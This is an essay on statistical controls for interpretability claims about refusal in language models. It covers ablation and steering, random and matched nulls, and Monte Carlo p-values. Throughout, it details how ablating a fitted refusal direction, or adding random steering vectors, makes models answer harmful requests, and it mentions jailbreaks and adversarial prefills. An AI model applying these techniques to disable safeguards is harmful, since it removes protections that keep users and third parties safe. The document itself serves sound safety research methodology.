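# Choosing null controls for claims about what causes refusal in language models

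## What a null control must show

Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a crime. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks compute their outputs, want to know which parts of a model produce these refusals. They usually remove or alter one part while the model runs and count how often the model still refuses. If the count drops, they conclude that this part was responsible.

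Damaging almost any part of a language model badly enough will change its refusals along with everything else, so it is easy to conclude wrongly that a particular part causes refusal. To guard against this, researchers run a null control, which applies the same intervention to a target that lacks the property under test, such as a randomly drawn part of the model. If refusals fall just as far there, the original result showed only that the model reacts to damage. When a study finds no effect, readers also need a positive control, an intervention already known to change the behaviour, to show that the test could have detected a change.

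### The parts of a model

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, for each one. The vector passes through a stack of layers. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write each layer as two additions:

x̃ = x + Attn(x), then x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

Attn is the attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and MLP is a block that processes each token separately. The running vector x is called the residual stream. Layers add to it rather than overwrite it, so whatever an early layer writes stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. Each attention block has several attention heads that work in parallel. GPT-2 small, an old and much-studied model, has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

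Activations are the numbers inside the model while it runs, and a direction is a vector of length one in the space of activations. Researchers often fit a direction by averaging the activations separately on two kinds of prompt, such as harmful and harmless ones, and taking the difference. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) also yields directions. It is an auxiliary network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions, and each entry is called an SAE feature. A circuit is a set of heads, features or other parts, with the connections between them, that researchers say carries out one behaviour. A component is any of these things that an experiment can target.

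Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its value. Setting the component of x along a direction r to zero gives x′ = x − (r · x) r. If x is (3, 4) and r is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). Steering adds a vector while the model runs, x′ = x + αv, where α sets the strength. Arditi and colleagues used both operations on 13 open chat models. For each model, they reported a single direction that reduced refusals of harmful requests when ablated and produced refusals of harmless ones when added.

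### Refusal is one thing, harmlessness another

A model refuses when it declines the request, and an output is harmless when it contains nothing harmful. The two mostly occur together in a working model, but in a damaged model one can occur without the other, so measuring one does not establish the other.

In a hypothetical experiment, a team gives a model the same 100 harmful requests under three conditions: with no intervention, after ablating a direction the team fitted to refusal, and after a large random ablation as the null control. The team then reads every output.

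| Output | Untouched | Fitted direction ablated | Large random ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent refusal | 96 | 10 | 30 |
| Coherent answer with harmful content | 4 | 84 | 2 |
| Garbled text | 0 | 6 | 68 |

If the team had only searched the outputs for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" instead of reading them, garbled text would have counted as "no refusal" because it contains no such phrase. Refusals would then have fallen by 86 points for the fitted direction and by 66 for the random ablation, and the control would have seemed to reproduce three quarters of the effect. But the fitted direction produced 80 more harmful answers, while the random ablation produced two fewer, because its garbled outputs were neither useful nor harmful.

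*REFLECTOR* (2026), a study of defences against jailbreaks (prompts built to get around refusals), points out that keyword matching counts noise such as "####" as a successful attack. It calls such noise a safe refusal, which seems half right, because the noise is safe but doesn't decline anything. Keyword matching also misses replies that give away part of the harmful content without the usual phrases of agreement.

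Arditi and colleagues were aware of the problem and used two scores. Their refusal score looks for stock phrases, and their safety score comes from Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content. Using both is an improvement, but by a harmfulness score alone, the broken model in the table would be the safest of the three, with 98 harmless outputs in 100. Researchers therefore still need to count incoherent outputs. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), a study of refusal in models that can call software tools, does this. It measures refusal only among coherent outputs, reports the share of degenerate outputs beside the refusal rate, and treats the rate as meaningless once that share passes 25%. Under this rule, the random ablation in the table gets no refusal rate, which is right because the 32 requests that still drew coherent replies may not be representative of the 100.

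### Two choices that get confused

Every ablation study needs a replacement value and a comparison target.

The replacement value is the value an ablation puts in place of the original. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average over a dataset, and resample ablation uses the component's value on another input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the mean slightly more principled than zero, because zero has no special meaning for an activation. They generally prefer values from a second, carefully chosen prompt, which tend to keep the model closer to its normal states.

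The comparison target gets the same treatment as the original target, and it can be random, matched or off-target. A matched target is chosen at random but shares some property with the original that might explain the effect by itself, such as the number of heads in each layer or the length of the change to the activations. An off-target one is a component that the same search procedure tied to a different behaviour.

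Suppose a team zeroes the outputs of five heads and refusals fall by 40 points. When the team replaces those outputs with their means instead, refusals fall by only 5 points, so most of the original effect came from using zeros. The team still doesn't know whether five other heads would have had as large an effect. Zeroing five others would test this, but it wouldn't show how far the zeros had pushed the model into states that don't normally occur, so the team needs both checks.

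Published advice tends to cover one choice at a time. Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion I5 — Confound Control*, part of an online set of standards for interpretability claims, covers the replacement value by calling for a comparison of mean, zero and resample ablation. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), on an image model, notes that studies often leave the replacement value implicit, but focuses on the target, examining how much of the effect would follow from any perturbation of the same size in the same place. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) calls an equal-sized random ablation "recommended and common practice" and averages over 10 random sets of components. Those sets are drawn from a pool that still contains the targeted components, so they can include some of the parts under test, which if anything makes the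 control harder to beat.

The quality of a null control matters more than its presence. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically picks up about 1/64 of an activation's length, so ablating it changes very little, and a fitted direction with a larger effect has passed only a weak test. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, proposes a stricter standard. The null should match, as closely as the construction allows, whatever could produce the effect by itself, and it should carry no information about the variable under test. The researcher should also measure and report any remaining mismatch, particularly in the size of the edits, because directions of equal length do not produce edits of equal size.

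In Eftekharizadeh's experiment, models answered multiple-choice questions that included a sentence attributing a wrong option to an expert, and then explained their answers. Eftekharizadeh fitted a direction to predict which option the sentence named and tested whether that direction influenced the explanation. In the strongest case, the direction predicted the cue with an R² of 0.95, and its effect was larger than that of a random direction with matched geometry in all three runs. But a direction fitted by the same procedure with shuffled cue labels reproduced 61 to 76% of that effect, with edits of comparable size. Most of the cue's apparent influence therefore came from somewhere in the fitting procedure, and the comparison with a random direction had not revealed this. The equivalent control for refusal would be a direction fitted after shuffling the labels that mark prompts as harmful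 or harmless.

Hunter, Koenig and Bind (2025), in *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework*, distinguish a null treatment-control, whose outcome researchers assume to be zero, from a placebo, which researchers often expect to have some effect. Most random ablations are placebos by this definition, because they have some effect, and the evidence is how much larger the effect of ablating the target is. A null control in their sense would run the whole procedure without changing anything in the model. If it fails, it reveals a flaw in the experiment but cannot correct it. In a brain-stimulation study they describe, some participants who received no stimulation still changed in response accuracy, which cast doubt on the same measure in everyone else.

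### How many draws

Once a study has its null, it has to decide how often to draw from it. Say it draws B random targets, and k of them have an effect at least as large as the observed one. The Monte Carlo p-value is

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

If the target is no different from the controls, its effect is one more draw from the same distribution, so it is equally likely to have any rank among the B + 1 effects. The probability that k or fewer of the B controls match or beat it is therefore (k + 1)/(B + 1). Phipson and Smyth (2010) give this derivation in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*.

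Three random directions cannot bring p below 0.25, however large the difference looks. Nineteen give p = 0.05 if none matches the target and 0.10 if one does. With 999, the lowest possible p is 0.001. The ten random sets in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* are enough for a rough average, but in a test of this kind they could not bring p below 1/11, about 0.09.

Calculating the p-value as k/B gives exactly zero when no draw matches the target, and Phipson and Smyth show that it produces more false positives than the threshold allows. With 20 draws and a threshold of 0.05, a target with nothing special about it passes 2 times in 21, or 9.5% of the time. The error becomes serious when a study runs many tests. In their example from genetics, 1,000 random permutations for each of 30,000 genes yield about 30 p-values of exactly zero even if no gene has an effect, and no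 later correction will remove them. Interpretability studies that test every layer or every head face the same problem on a smaller scale. A study that tests 32 layers and divides the 0.05 threshold by 32 to correct for multiple tests needs at least 639 draws per layer before any layer can pass.

B is the number of random targets, so one random direction run on a thousand prompts counts as one draw, even though its effect is estimated precisely. The argument from ranks also assumes that the researchers did not pick their target for having the largest effect. If they picked it that way from several hundred candidates, it should beat single random draws even when none of the candidates matters. In that case, either the comparison has to use fresh data or each random draw has to go through the same search.

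Even a tiny p-value is only as informative as the null behind it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found apparently significant brain activity, using an analysis that did not correct for multiple tests. The paper reports a similar result for BERT, an early language model. Simple classifiers reading BERT's activations could tell positive from negative film reviews well above chance at every layer, but at no layer did they do significantly better than classifiers trained on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The above-chance accuracy therefore showed that sentiment was readable from the activations, but not that training had put it there.

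### What a result entitles a study to claim

Claims about a component and refusal come in rising order of strength:

1. An effect exists. Ablating or steering the component changes refusals on the prompts tested.
2. The effect exceeds controls. Comparable targets, treated the same way, do less.
3. The effect is specific. Refusal changes and other behaviours largely do not.
4. The component has a stated role, for example that it detects harmful requests and passes the result to the parts that write the refusal.

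*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) uses a similar ladder for heads in GPT-2. The evidence for specificity weakened in a larger rerun, so the paper does not claim it.

Claims about what causes refusal are often worded more strongly than the evidence supports. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal as their worked example in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. If a classifier can predict refusal from a layer's activations, researchers may say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. If an intervention there changes refusals, they may say so for the conditions they tested, but not that they have found *the* refusal mechanism or that the result will hold for new jailbreaks. Joshi and colleagues also had language models grade 185 claims from 50 interpretability papers, and 53.5% of the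 claims allowed a stronger causal reading than the method supported. This figure is uncertain because the grading models agreed only moderately on how strong a given wording was. Joshi and colleagues warn against taking it as a sign that the findings are unreliable, but it is still plausible as a measure of loose wording.

A component is necessary for refusal if refusal fails without it, and sufficient if intervening on it produces refusal. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy circuit, in which components A and B feed into C, to show that neither property implies the other. If C needs both inputs, A and B are each necessary but not sufficient, because removing either one breaks the behaviour and restoring only one in a run that lacks both doesn't bring it back. If C needs only one input, each is sufficient but not necessary, because restoring either one brings the behaviour back and removing either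 one has no effect. Real models also contain redundant components. When researchers ablate certain heads, backup heads compensate for part of the loss, about 70% of it in one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite. An ablation that barely reduces refusals may therefore still have removed an important component.

Joshi and colleagues argue that an average effect over many prompts does not establish necessity, because necessity is a claim about what would have happened on a particular input. A study can partly meet this standard by reporting the prompts on which refusal failed and the replacement value it used. A model's first layer is necessary for refusal, but also for everything else the model does, so a claim of necessity means little until someone has shown that the effect is specific to refusal. Arditi and colleagues describe their direction as both necessary and sufficient. Those claims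 rest on separate experiments, and each needs its own null: ablating other directions for necessity, and adding other vectors for sufficiency.

### What papers leave unsaid

Concluding that a component causes refusal because refusals changed when we intervened on it requires assumptions, usually called identification assumptions. For example, the intervention must not have activated a normally dormant pathway, and the metric must track the behaviour it stands for. Phrase matching violates the assumption about the metric when the model produces garbage.

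In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (May 2026), Lin and Liu checked whether ten papers state their identification assumptions. They chose the papers by hand to cover four lines of work (circuit discovery, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing), several publication venues, and both pioneering and more recent work. One person coded all ten. None had a section dedicated to identification assumptions. Six discussed them in part and four not at all. Five offered a validation score, such as how faithfully a circuit reproduces the model's output, as support for a causal claim without separately stating what must be true for the score to support it.

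Ten hand-picked papers cannot show how common the gap is, and Lin and Liu do not claim that they can. None of the ten is about refusal. A follow-up with two coders and 30 papers also found no dedicated section, but the coders worked from titles, abstracts and basic metadata, which would rarely reveal a section in the main text, so this result adds little to the first. A more telling finding from the original ten is that only two papers clearly separated validation scores from the assumptions behind a causal claim, and the main contribution of both was to show how such scores fail.

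## Removing the refusal direction or a random one

Most current work on refusal directions builds on the 2024 experiments of Arditi and colleagues. They studied 13 chat models from five families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded its activations at every layer, on the few template tokens that follow the user's instruction. At each layer and token position, they subtracted the average harmless activation from the average harmful one to get a difference-in-means vector, r. Dividing r by its length gives a direction, r̂.

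They tested this direction with both of the operations introduced earlier, ablation and addition. In their notation, ablation is

x′ = x − r̂r̂ᵀx

Here r̂ᵀx is the distance that x extends along r̂. Arditi and colleagues did this at every layer and every token, so that no later layer could use the direction. To test the opposite effect, they added the full vector r only at the layer it came from. Llama-3 8B responded to 95% of 100 harmful requests with a stock refusal phrase before ablation and 1% after. The classifier Llama Guard 2 judged 97% of the model's outputs safe before ablation and 15% after. Adding r made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous.

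The two results together are stronger evidence than either alone, because general damage could lower refusals but would hardly produce a fluent refusal to discuss yoga. Arditi and colleagues also found that, after ablation, scores on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, fell by at most 2 points in any of the 13 models. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell in all 13, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. The researchers suggest that this is because its questions on conspiracies and stereotypes are close to the topics that models refuse.

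The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before the conversation. On a second set of harmful requests, the ablated Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers 79.9% of the time without its default system prompt and 22.6% of the time with it. The direction was therefore much closer to necessary for refusal without the system prompt than with it.

Arditi and colleagues report no random-direction control in the main text or the appendices. Their only random comparison is in a separate experiment, where they compared an adversarial suffix (a string that defeats refusal when appended to a request) with random strings of the same length. Their paper shows that ablating the refusal direction greatly reduces refusals and mostly spares general ability, but it doesn't show how far refusals would have fallen if they had ablated a different direction.

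### How they chose one vector

Each layer and token position yields its own difference-in-means vector. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers, and Arditi and colleagues chose its vector from the fifth token from the end, so they had at least 160 candidates.

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" scored every candidate direction on 32 harmful and 32 harmless validation prompts and selected the one whose ablation most reduced the odds that the model would begin with a refusal. The selected direction also had to induce refusal when added, and ablating it had to leave the model's output probabilities on harmless prompts almost unchanged. The paper excluded directions from the last fifth of the layers because they might encode little more than the word "I", which begins many refusals.

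The selected vectors differed considerably between models. In Llama-3 8B the vector came from layer 12 of 32, and in Qwen 72B from layer 62 of 80, just inside the cutoff. Adding the selected vector raised the average log-odds of a refusal opening on harmless prompts to 7.7 in Llama-3 8B, which is near certainty, but only to 0.13 in Llama-3 70B, which is barely better than even. Both models count among the 13 successes, but the selection data gave much stronger evidence in the 8B model that adding the vector is sufficient to cause refusal.

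### Why a random direction is a weak null

Suppose x has length 1 and d coordinates, and r̂ points in a uniformly random direction. The squared cosines between x and any d mutually perpendicular directions add up to 1. Because r̂ is equally likely to point in any direction, its expected squared cosine with x is 1/d, and its root-mean-square cosine is 1/√d. With d = 4,096, this is the 1/64 given earlier, or about 1.6% of the activation's length.

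A fitted direction usually overlaps with activations far more than a random one does. If its cosine with x were 0.3, for example, ablating it would remove a component 30% as long as x, about 19 times as long as what a random direction typically removes. Ablating k perpendicular random directions removes a component whose root-mean-square length is √(k/d) times the length of x. Ten random directions therefore remove about 5%, and matching the fitted direction would take about 369.

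In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and an activation has a standard deviation of 1/64. A cosine of 0.3 is 19 standard deviations from zero, so no feasible number of random draws will produce one. A study with 999 random directions can therefore report p = 0.001 after comparing one large edit with 999 small ones. Removing a random direction does show that the intervention code doesn't break the model by itself, but not that an edit as large as the fitted one would have left refusal unchanged.

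### Matching the size of the edit

One remedy is to keep the size of the edit and change only where it points. A displacement-matched control draws a random unit vector u and sets

x′ = x − (r̂ᵀx)u

Each activation then moves exactly as far as it would if the refusal direction were ablated. If the model still refuses, the size of the edit can't explain why ablating the refusal direction stopped it from refusing. This is a much harder test than an ordinary random ablation, but it introduces other mismatches.

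The most serious problem with a control that subtracts r̂ᵀx along a random direction u appears when the edit is repeated. Ablating the refusal direction r̂ a second time in a row does nothing, because r̂ᵀx is already zero. The control leaves r̂ᵀx in place, so each repetition pushes the activation further along u. Arditi and colleagues edited the residual stream before each attention block and each MLP block, which makes 64 edits in a 32-layer model. If each edit pushed the activation by 30% of its original length, the 64 pushes would add up to about 19 times that length, which would break any model. A researcher can avoid this by editing only one layer, or by measuring how much the ablated run removes at each step and subtracting those amounts along u.

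Even a single edit affects the activation differently in the two conditions. Ablation sets the coordinate along r̂ to zero and, with a cosine of 0.3, shortens x to about 95% of its length. The control lengthens x to about 104% and leaves a large negative value along u, where the value is normally near zero. Arditi and colleagues found that ablation moved harmful activations towards harmless ones, which the model routinely produces. A push along u will more often produce an activation unlike those that normally occur. So if the control leaves refusal intact, that is good evidence for the fitted direction, but if it produces incoherent text, that is weak evidence either way.

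The control can also carry information about whether a prompt is harmful. If r̂ᵀx is larger for harmful prompts than for harmless ones, subtracting that amount along u transfers the difference to the component along u. Using the amounts from other randomly chosen prompts would break this link while keeping the same spread of edit sizes.

Rescaling the activation after ablation restores its original length, but doesn't make the refusal direction and a random one move it equally far. If the activation has a cosine of 0.3 with the refusal direction, ablating that direction and rescaling still moves the activation by about 30% of its length, against 1.6% for a random direction. Foo and Lee (2026) rescaled this way in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, so their random ablations match the refusal-direction ones in final length but not in displacement.

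### Two clean results from 2026

Foo and Lee studied models that take spoken requests through a speech front end attached to an ordinary language model. They wanted to know which of the two parts refusals depend on. They used 588 pairs of harmful and benign spoken prompts, fitted a direction at each site they tested, and ablated it at that site alone. Their main test used four categories of harm held out from the fitting.

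The measure is the log of the ratio between the total probability of words that open a refusal and that of words that open a compliant answer. In Qwen2.5-Omni, ablating the direction fitted at layer 16 lowered this measure by 7.10 on harmful prompts, taking the typical odds of a refusal opening from roughly 940 to 1 to slightly below even. Four random directions at each site changed the measure by at most 0.02 on average, or about 2% of the odds. The full replies also changed in this model. Ablating the fitted direction turned 75% of the original refusals into harmful answers, while ablating a random direction turned none. In two of the other models, Ultravox and DeSTA, ablating the fitted direction moved the measure by a similar amount but produced harmful answers in only 10% and 0% of cases, so a change in the likely first word doesn't always change whether the model complies.

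With four random draws, a rank-based p-value can't go below 0.2, but that limit seems minor given a gap of more than 300-fold. The main concern is the size of the edits, and the study contains two better comparisons.

One control is the direction fitted at layer 8. Like the one at layer 16, it separated harmful from benign prompts almost perfectly, but ablating it changed the measure by only 0.10. Both directions came from the same procedure and prompts, so separating the prompts well is not enough for ablation to have a large effect. Layer 8 may still contribute something. When Foo and Lee ablated the directions at layers 8 to 15 together, the measure fell by 6.01, possibly because later layers compensate when only one early direction is removed. But ablating the layer 15 direction has a large effect by itself, so the joint test can't show whether layer 8 contributes.

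For the other comparison, Foo and Lee fitted directions to the difference between two groups of benign prompts. These directions were fitted in the same way as the refusal direction but contain no contrast in harm. Over eight splits, their average absolute effect was 0.47 and the largest was 1.89. The average is more than 20 times the random-direction bound, which shows how much fitting to real activations can by itself increase a null direction's effect. Foo and Lee call the result ambiguous under the rule they had set in advance and describe their direction as linked to refusal rather than specific to harm.

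The stricter null matters because part of the original effect seems to come from the form of the prompts. The harmful prompts were natural requests, while the benign ones came from templates. When Foo and Lee refitted the direction with naturally worded benign prompts, the effect at layer 16 shrank from 7.10 to 1.79. This is still well above the effect of random directions, which did nothing, but slightly smaller than the largest of the eight benign-versus-benign effects. The second comparison is rough because those eight splits were not a null for the refitted direction, but an effect of 1.79 needs a better null than a random direction.

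In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) raise the same concern about Arditi and colleagues, who took their harmful and harmless prompts from unrelated datasets. Any other difference between the two sets can enter the fitted direction. Itai and colleagues built pairs of prompts that share a template and differ only in the phrase that should cause the model to decline. Steering with directions from these pairs had larger effects than steering with directions from unrelated sets, and random vectors had no effect. In Foo and Lee's study, by contrast, more natural prompts weakened the effect. The two studies used different models and interventions, so neither result can be used to predict how directions from matched prompts would affect the original 13 models.

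The other clean result concerns a behaviour related to refusal, asking a clarifying question instead of answering. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) gave Llama-3.3-70B everyday requests with a mildly unkind or misleading premise. The model answered some and asked a clarifying question about others. Jalal-Kamali fitted a direction to this difference on 50 prompts, ablated it at all 80 layers while the model responded to another 50, and then repeated the test with the two sets swapped.

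| Test half | Clarifying questions, no ablation | Fitted direction ablated | Random direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 21 of 50 | 9 of 50 | 19 of 50 |
| Second | 23 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 23 of 50 |

The random ablation changed the wording of 42 replies in the first half and 44 in the second, so it did affect the model's output. This check is useful because a bug that left the activations unchanged would also have produced a perfect null.

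Removing the fitted refusal direction and removing a random one can both change a reply's wording without being comparable edits. The activations have 8,192 coordinates, so removing a random direction takes out a component about 1.1% as long as the activation. The model always chose its most probable next token, so a tiny change could flip one close choice and alter the rest of the reply. Changed wording is therefore a very sensitive sign of an edit but a poor measure of its size. The study's p-values (0.004 and 7.6 × 10⁻⁶) come from comparing the fitted ablation with no ablation, prompt by prompt. They don't measure how the fitted direction ranks among other directions, and each half of the study tested only one random direction.

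### Random directions that changed behaviour

Ablating random directions can also make a model answer more harmful requests. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) tested a method for finding several refusal directions at once, mainly on four sizes of Qwen3. As a control, Winninger ablated one, three and five random directions. In the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, the share of harmful requests answered rose from 0.22 to 0.45. Garbled text can't explain this increase, because Winninger counted an answer only if the model both agreed to help and gave harmful information.

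Removing five fitted directions from the same model raised the share from 0.20 to 0.94, so random directions reproduced roughly 30% of that rise. Researchers who reported only the fitted result would have attributed the whole increase to the refusal directions.

In the larger models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, removing up to ten random directions did not change refusal rates. The 8B result is informative because removing five fitted directions raised the rate of harmful answers from 0 to 0.73, so this kind of edit could change the model's behavior. The 14B result is less informative. Removing five fitted directions gave a rate of only 0.19, and removing one gave only 0.06, so the random directions may have had no effect partly because hardly any of these ablations could shift the model.

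Winninger also ablated the lower-ranked fitted directions without the first one, which was much less effective. These directions are a stricter control than random ones because they came from the same activations and algorithm, but they may carry part of the refusal signal.

The second exception comes from *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, in which Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) forced models to begin a reply with words chosen to draw out a harmful continuation, a technique called an adversarial prefill. For most prompts, an automated procedure generated candidate openings and ranked them for each model. The remaining prompts used the stock opening "Sure, here is". The researchers then asked the model whether it had intended its reply. The recognition gap is the share of ordinary replies that a model reports as intended minus the share of prefilled replies that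 it reports as intended. A large gap suggests that the model can tell the two apart.

Nguyen and colleagues ablated the refusal direction to test whether this ability depended on it, then did the same with ten random directions per model. All gaps below are in percentage points.

| Model | Gap before ablation | Refusal direction ablated | Random directions ablated: mean (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
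| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.6 | −0.1 | 10.9 (6.0 to 15.8) |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.1 | −1.4 | 5.1 (3.8 to 7.3) |
| Qwen3-14B | 41.8 | 0.5 | −3.1 (−4.4 to −1.8) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 10.1 | 0.1 | 3.7 (1.0 to 6.4) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 13.1 | 2.4 | 17.6 (14.7 to 19.9) |

Removing random directions left the gap roughly unchanged only in Gemma-3-27B. In three models, it closed well over half of the gap, while removing the refusal direction closed all of it. In Qwen3-14B, each of the ten random directions eliminated the gap when removed, so the refusal direction had no advantage on this measure.

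The two interventions affected the separate rates differently. Before any ablation, Qwen3-14B claimed about 84% of its ordinary replies and 42% of its prefilled ones. Ablating the refusal direction brought both rates to about 74%. Ablating a random direction left the rate for ordinary replies at about 85% and raised the rate for prefilled ones to about 88%. A gap between two rates can close in several ways, so studies that use one should report both rates under the null as well as under the main intervention.

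However, different patterns don't support the stronger claim that recognition in Qwen3-14B depends on the refusal direction in particular, because removing any of the ten random directions also abolishes it. Nguyen and colleagues accept that the refusal direction is not the only mediator, but they still call it sufficient to account for the gap, which seems too strong for this model. In the four other models, removing the refusal direction had a larger effect than removing any of the ten random directions, though with only ten draws, the p-value for any one model can't fall below 0.09.

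General damage to the model is unlikely to explain why such small edits have such large effects, since MMLU scores stayed within about 2 points under either kind of ablation. The effects may partly occur because some behaviours are already close to a tipping point. Qwen3-1.7B answered a fifth of the harmful requests before any ablation, and it may have only narrowly refused many of the others.

The 1/√d figure may also understate the disturbance, because it compares the edit with the length of the whole activation, and a few coordinates may account for most of that length. If they account for 99% of the squared length, the remaining coordinates have only a tenth of the total length, so a random edit that is 1.6% of the total is about 16% of the length of the rest. None of these studies tested this explanation. A first step would be to report the size of the edit at each layer and how much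 the outputs changed on unrelated prompts.

### A null that searches as widely

Arditi and colleagues ablated the best of many vectors. As the discussion of p-values described, this gives their vector an advantage over single random draws, and the size of that advantage can be calculated.

Suppose a team tests m candidate directions against B random ones, and all their effects come from the same distribution. The largest effect is equally likely to belong to any of the m + B directions, so the best candidate beats every control with probability m/(m + B). In Llama-3 8B, at least 130 of the 160 candidates came from layers early enough to qualify. With 19 random controls, the best of 130 candidates would beat them all 87% of the time (130/149), although the p-value formula would give 0.05. Vectors from neighbouring layers resemble each other, so 130 overstates the number of independent candidates.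 But the best of only ten independent candidates would still beat all 19 controls 34% of the time.

Testing the selected direction on new prompts, as Arditi and colleagues did, rules out candidates that only looked good on the 32 validation prompts by luck. It doesn't remove the advantage of having picked the strongest from a set of directions whose effects really differ. That advantage can be large. The best of Foo and Lee's eight benign-versus-benign splits had four times the average effect of those splits, and about 27% of the effect of the harmful-versus-benign direction. A search over 130 such directions might well find a stronger one.

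This objection applies less to the newer studies. Jalal-Kamali took the direction from a layer in the middle of the range of layers where a classifier worked well, and did not choose it for its effect when ablated. Winninger chose layers and settings by classification accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues searched for the direction that best suppressed refusal, but then measured the recognition gap, so the search helped their result only to the extent that the gap is connected to refusal suppression.

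The null has to go through the same fitting as the refusal direction, as well as the same search. Searching through random directions is not enough, because the best of 130 random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.044 with a given activation, far below 0.3.

One way to build a null direction is to shuffle the harmful and harmless labels, refit a vector at every layer and position, apply the same selection rule and test the selected vector on new prompts. For difference-in-means vectors, however, the shuffled direction can still overlap substantially with the real one. When 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts are divided at random into two equal groups, the groups' shares of harmful prompts typically differ by about 6 percentage points, so the shuffled vector contains about 6% of the real harmful–harmless difference. This matters because the rest of the vector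 is averaged noise, which is also small, and ablation uses only the vector's direction. If the real difference is about as long as the typical spread of prompts within each set, the shuffled direction will have a root-mean-square cosine of about 0.45 with the real one.

Putting 64 harmful and 64 harmless prompts in each group removes the imbalance, as does splitting only benign prompts. The team also has to decide beforehand what to do when no null vector meets the selection conditions, which may happen often because the selected vector must induce refusal when added. They can count those searches as zero effect, which tests the whole procedure, or keep the strongest vector anyway, which gives a stricter null for the ablation result.

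Repeating the fitting and selection for a control takes a modest amount of time. Arditi and colleagues needed about five minutes to fit and select a direction in models of up to 14 billion parameters, and about an hour in the largest. Nineteen repetitions are enough for p = 0.05 if none of the resulting directions matches the real one. They would take roughly an hour and a half for a smaller model and 19 hours for a 70-billion-parameter one, plus the time to test each selected direction.

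## Adding a vector of the same strength

Ablating a random direction makes a weak null because it removes so little of the activation. Steering avoids that problem because the researcher chooses how much to add. In a matched-norm control, the random vector has the same norm, or length, as the vector under test. But a random vector of that length can change refusals by itself.

### How often random vectors change refusal

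In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested random steering vectors on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. Without steering, their models complied with none of the requests. They drew 1,000 random directions and added each at the middle layer, to nearly every token of the prompt and the reply. The added vector was 0.75 times as long as the layer's average activation in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.5 times as long in Qwen2.5-7B. Averaged over all vectors and requests, Llama gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time and Qwen 3.8%.

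Adding a perpendicular vector 0.75 times as long as an activation is a large edit. It turns the activation by about 37 degrees and makes it 25% longer, and it is about 48 times as large as the typical edit from ablating a random direction. Even so, Llama's accuracy on MMLU fell by less than 1%, so a check on general ability would not have revealed the damage.

Garbled text can't explain the harmful answers, because the model that judged them counted incoherent replies as safe. When people checked 100 of the Llama replies that the judge had called harmful, they agreed on 94. If they agreed at the same rate on all the replies judged harmful, Llama's rate of harmful replies would be about 4.3% instead of 4.6%. They did not look for harmful replies that the judge had missed.

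The models refused every request to begin with, so any change in compliance from a random vector had to be an increase. If a study starts from the same point and raises compliance to 5% with a fitted vector of this length, it has done only slightly better than the average random vector. Random vectors also differ a lot from each other. In Llama, 387 of the 1,000 vectors produced harmful answers to at least five of the 100 requests, as did 313 in Qwen. A study that tests only one random vector could easily pick one with a weak effect and underestimate how much random vectors can raise compliance.

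Korznikov and colleagues also steered Llama with 1,000 SAE features, again at 0.75 times the average activation length, and again got harmful answers 4.6% of the time. The features with the largest effects had innocuous labels. This rate isn't directly comparable with the one for random vectors, because the features were added at layer 19 and the random vectors at the middle layer, and random vectors had less effect in later layers. In a smaller test on one request, with both added at the same layer, SAE features raised compliance by 1 to 4 points more than random vectors did. Unrelated features from the same dictionary may therefore be a stricter null than random vectors for a study that steers with a refusal feature. Searching many such features can also turn up one with a large effect, as the strongest of the 1,000 changed the outcome on 35 of the 100 requests.

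The effects of these vectors do not seem to come from pointing away from the refusal direction. Korznikov and colleagues checked the 30 features with the largest effects and found an average cosine of only 0.027 with that direction. But for vectors built to change other behaviours, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, found that the cosine with the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in their effects on harmful compliance in five of six models. Both results can be true because overlap can explain differences between vectors only if the vectors differ in how much they overlap, and random vectors in thousands of dimensions hardly do.

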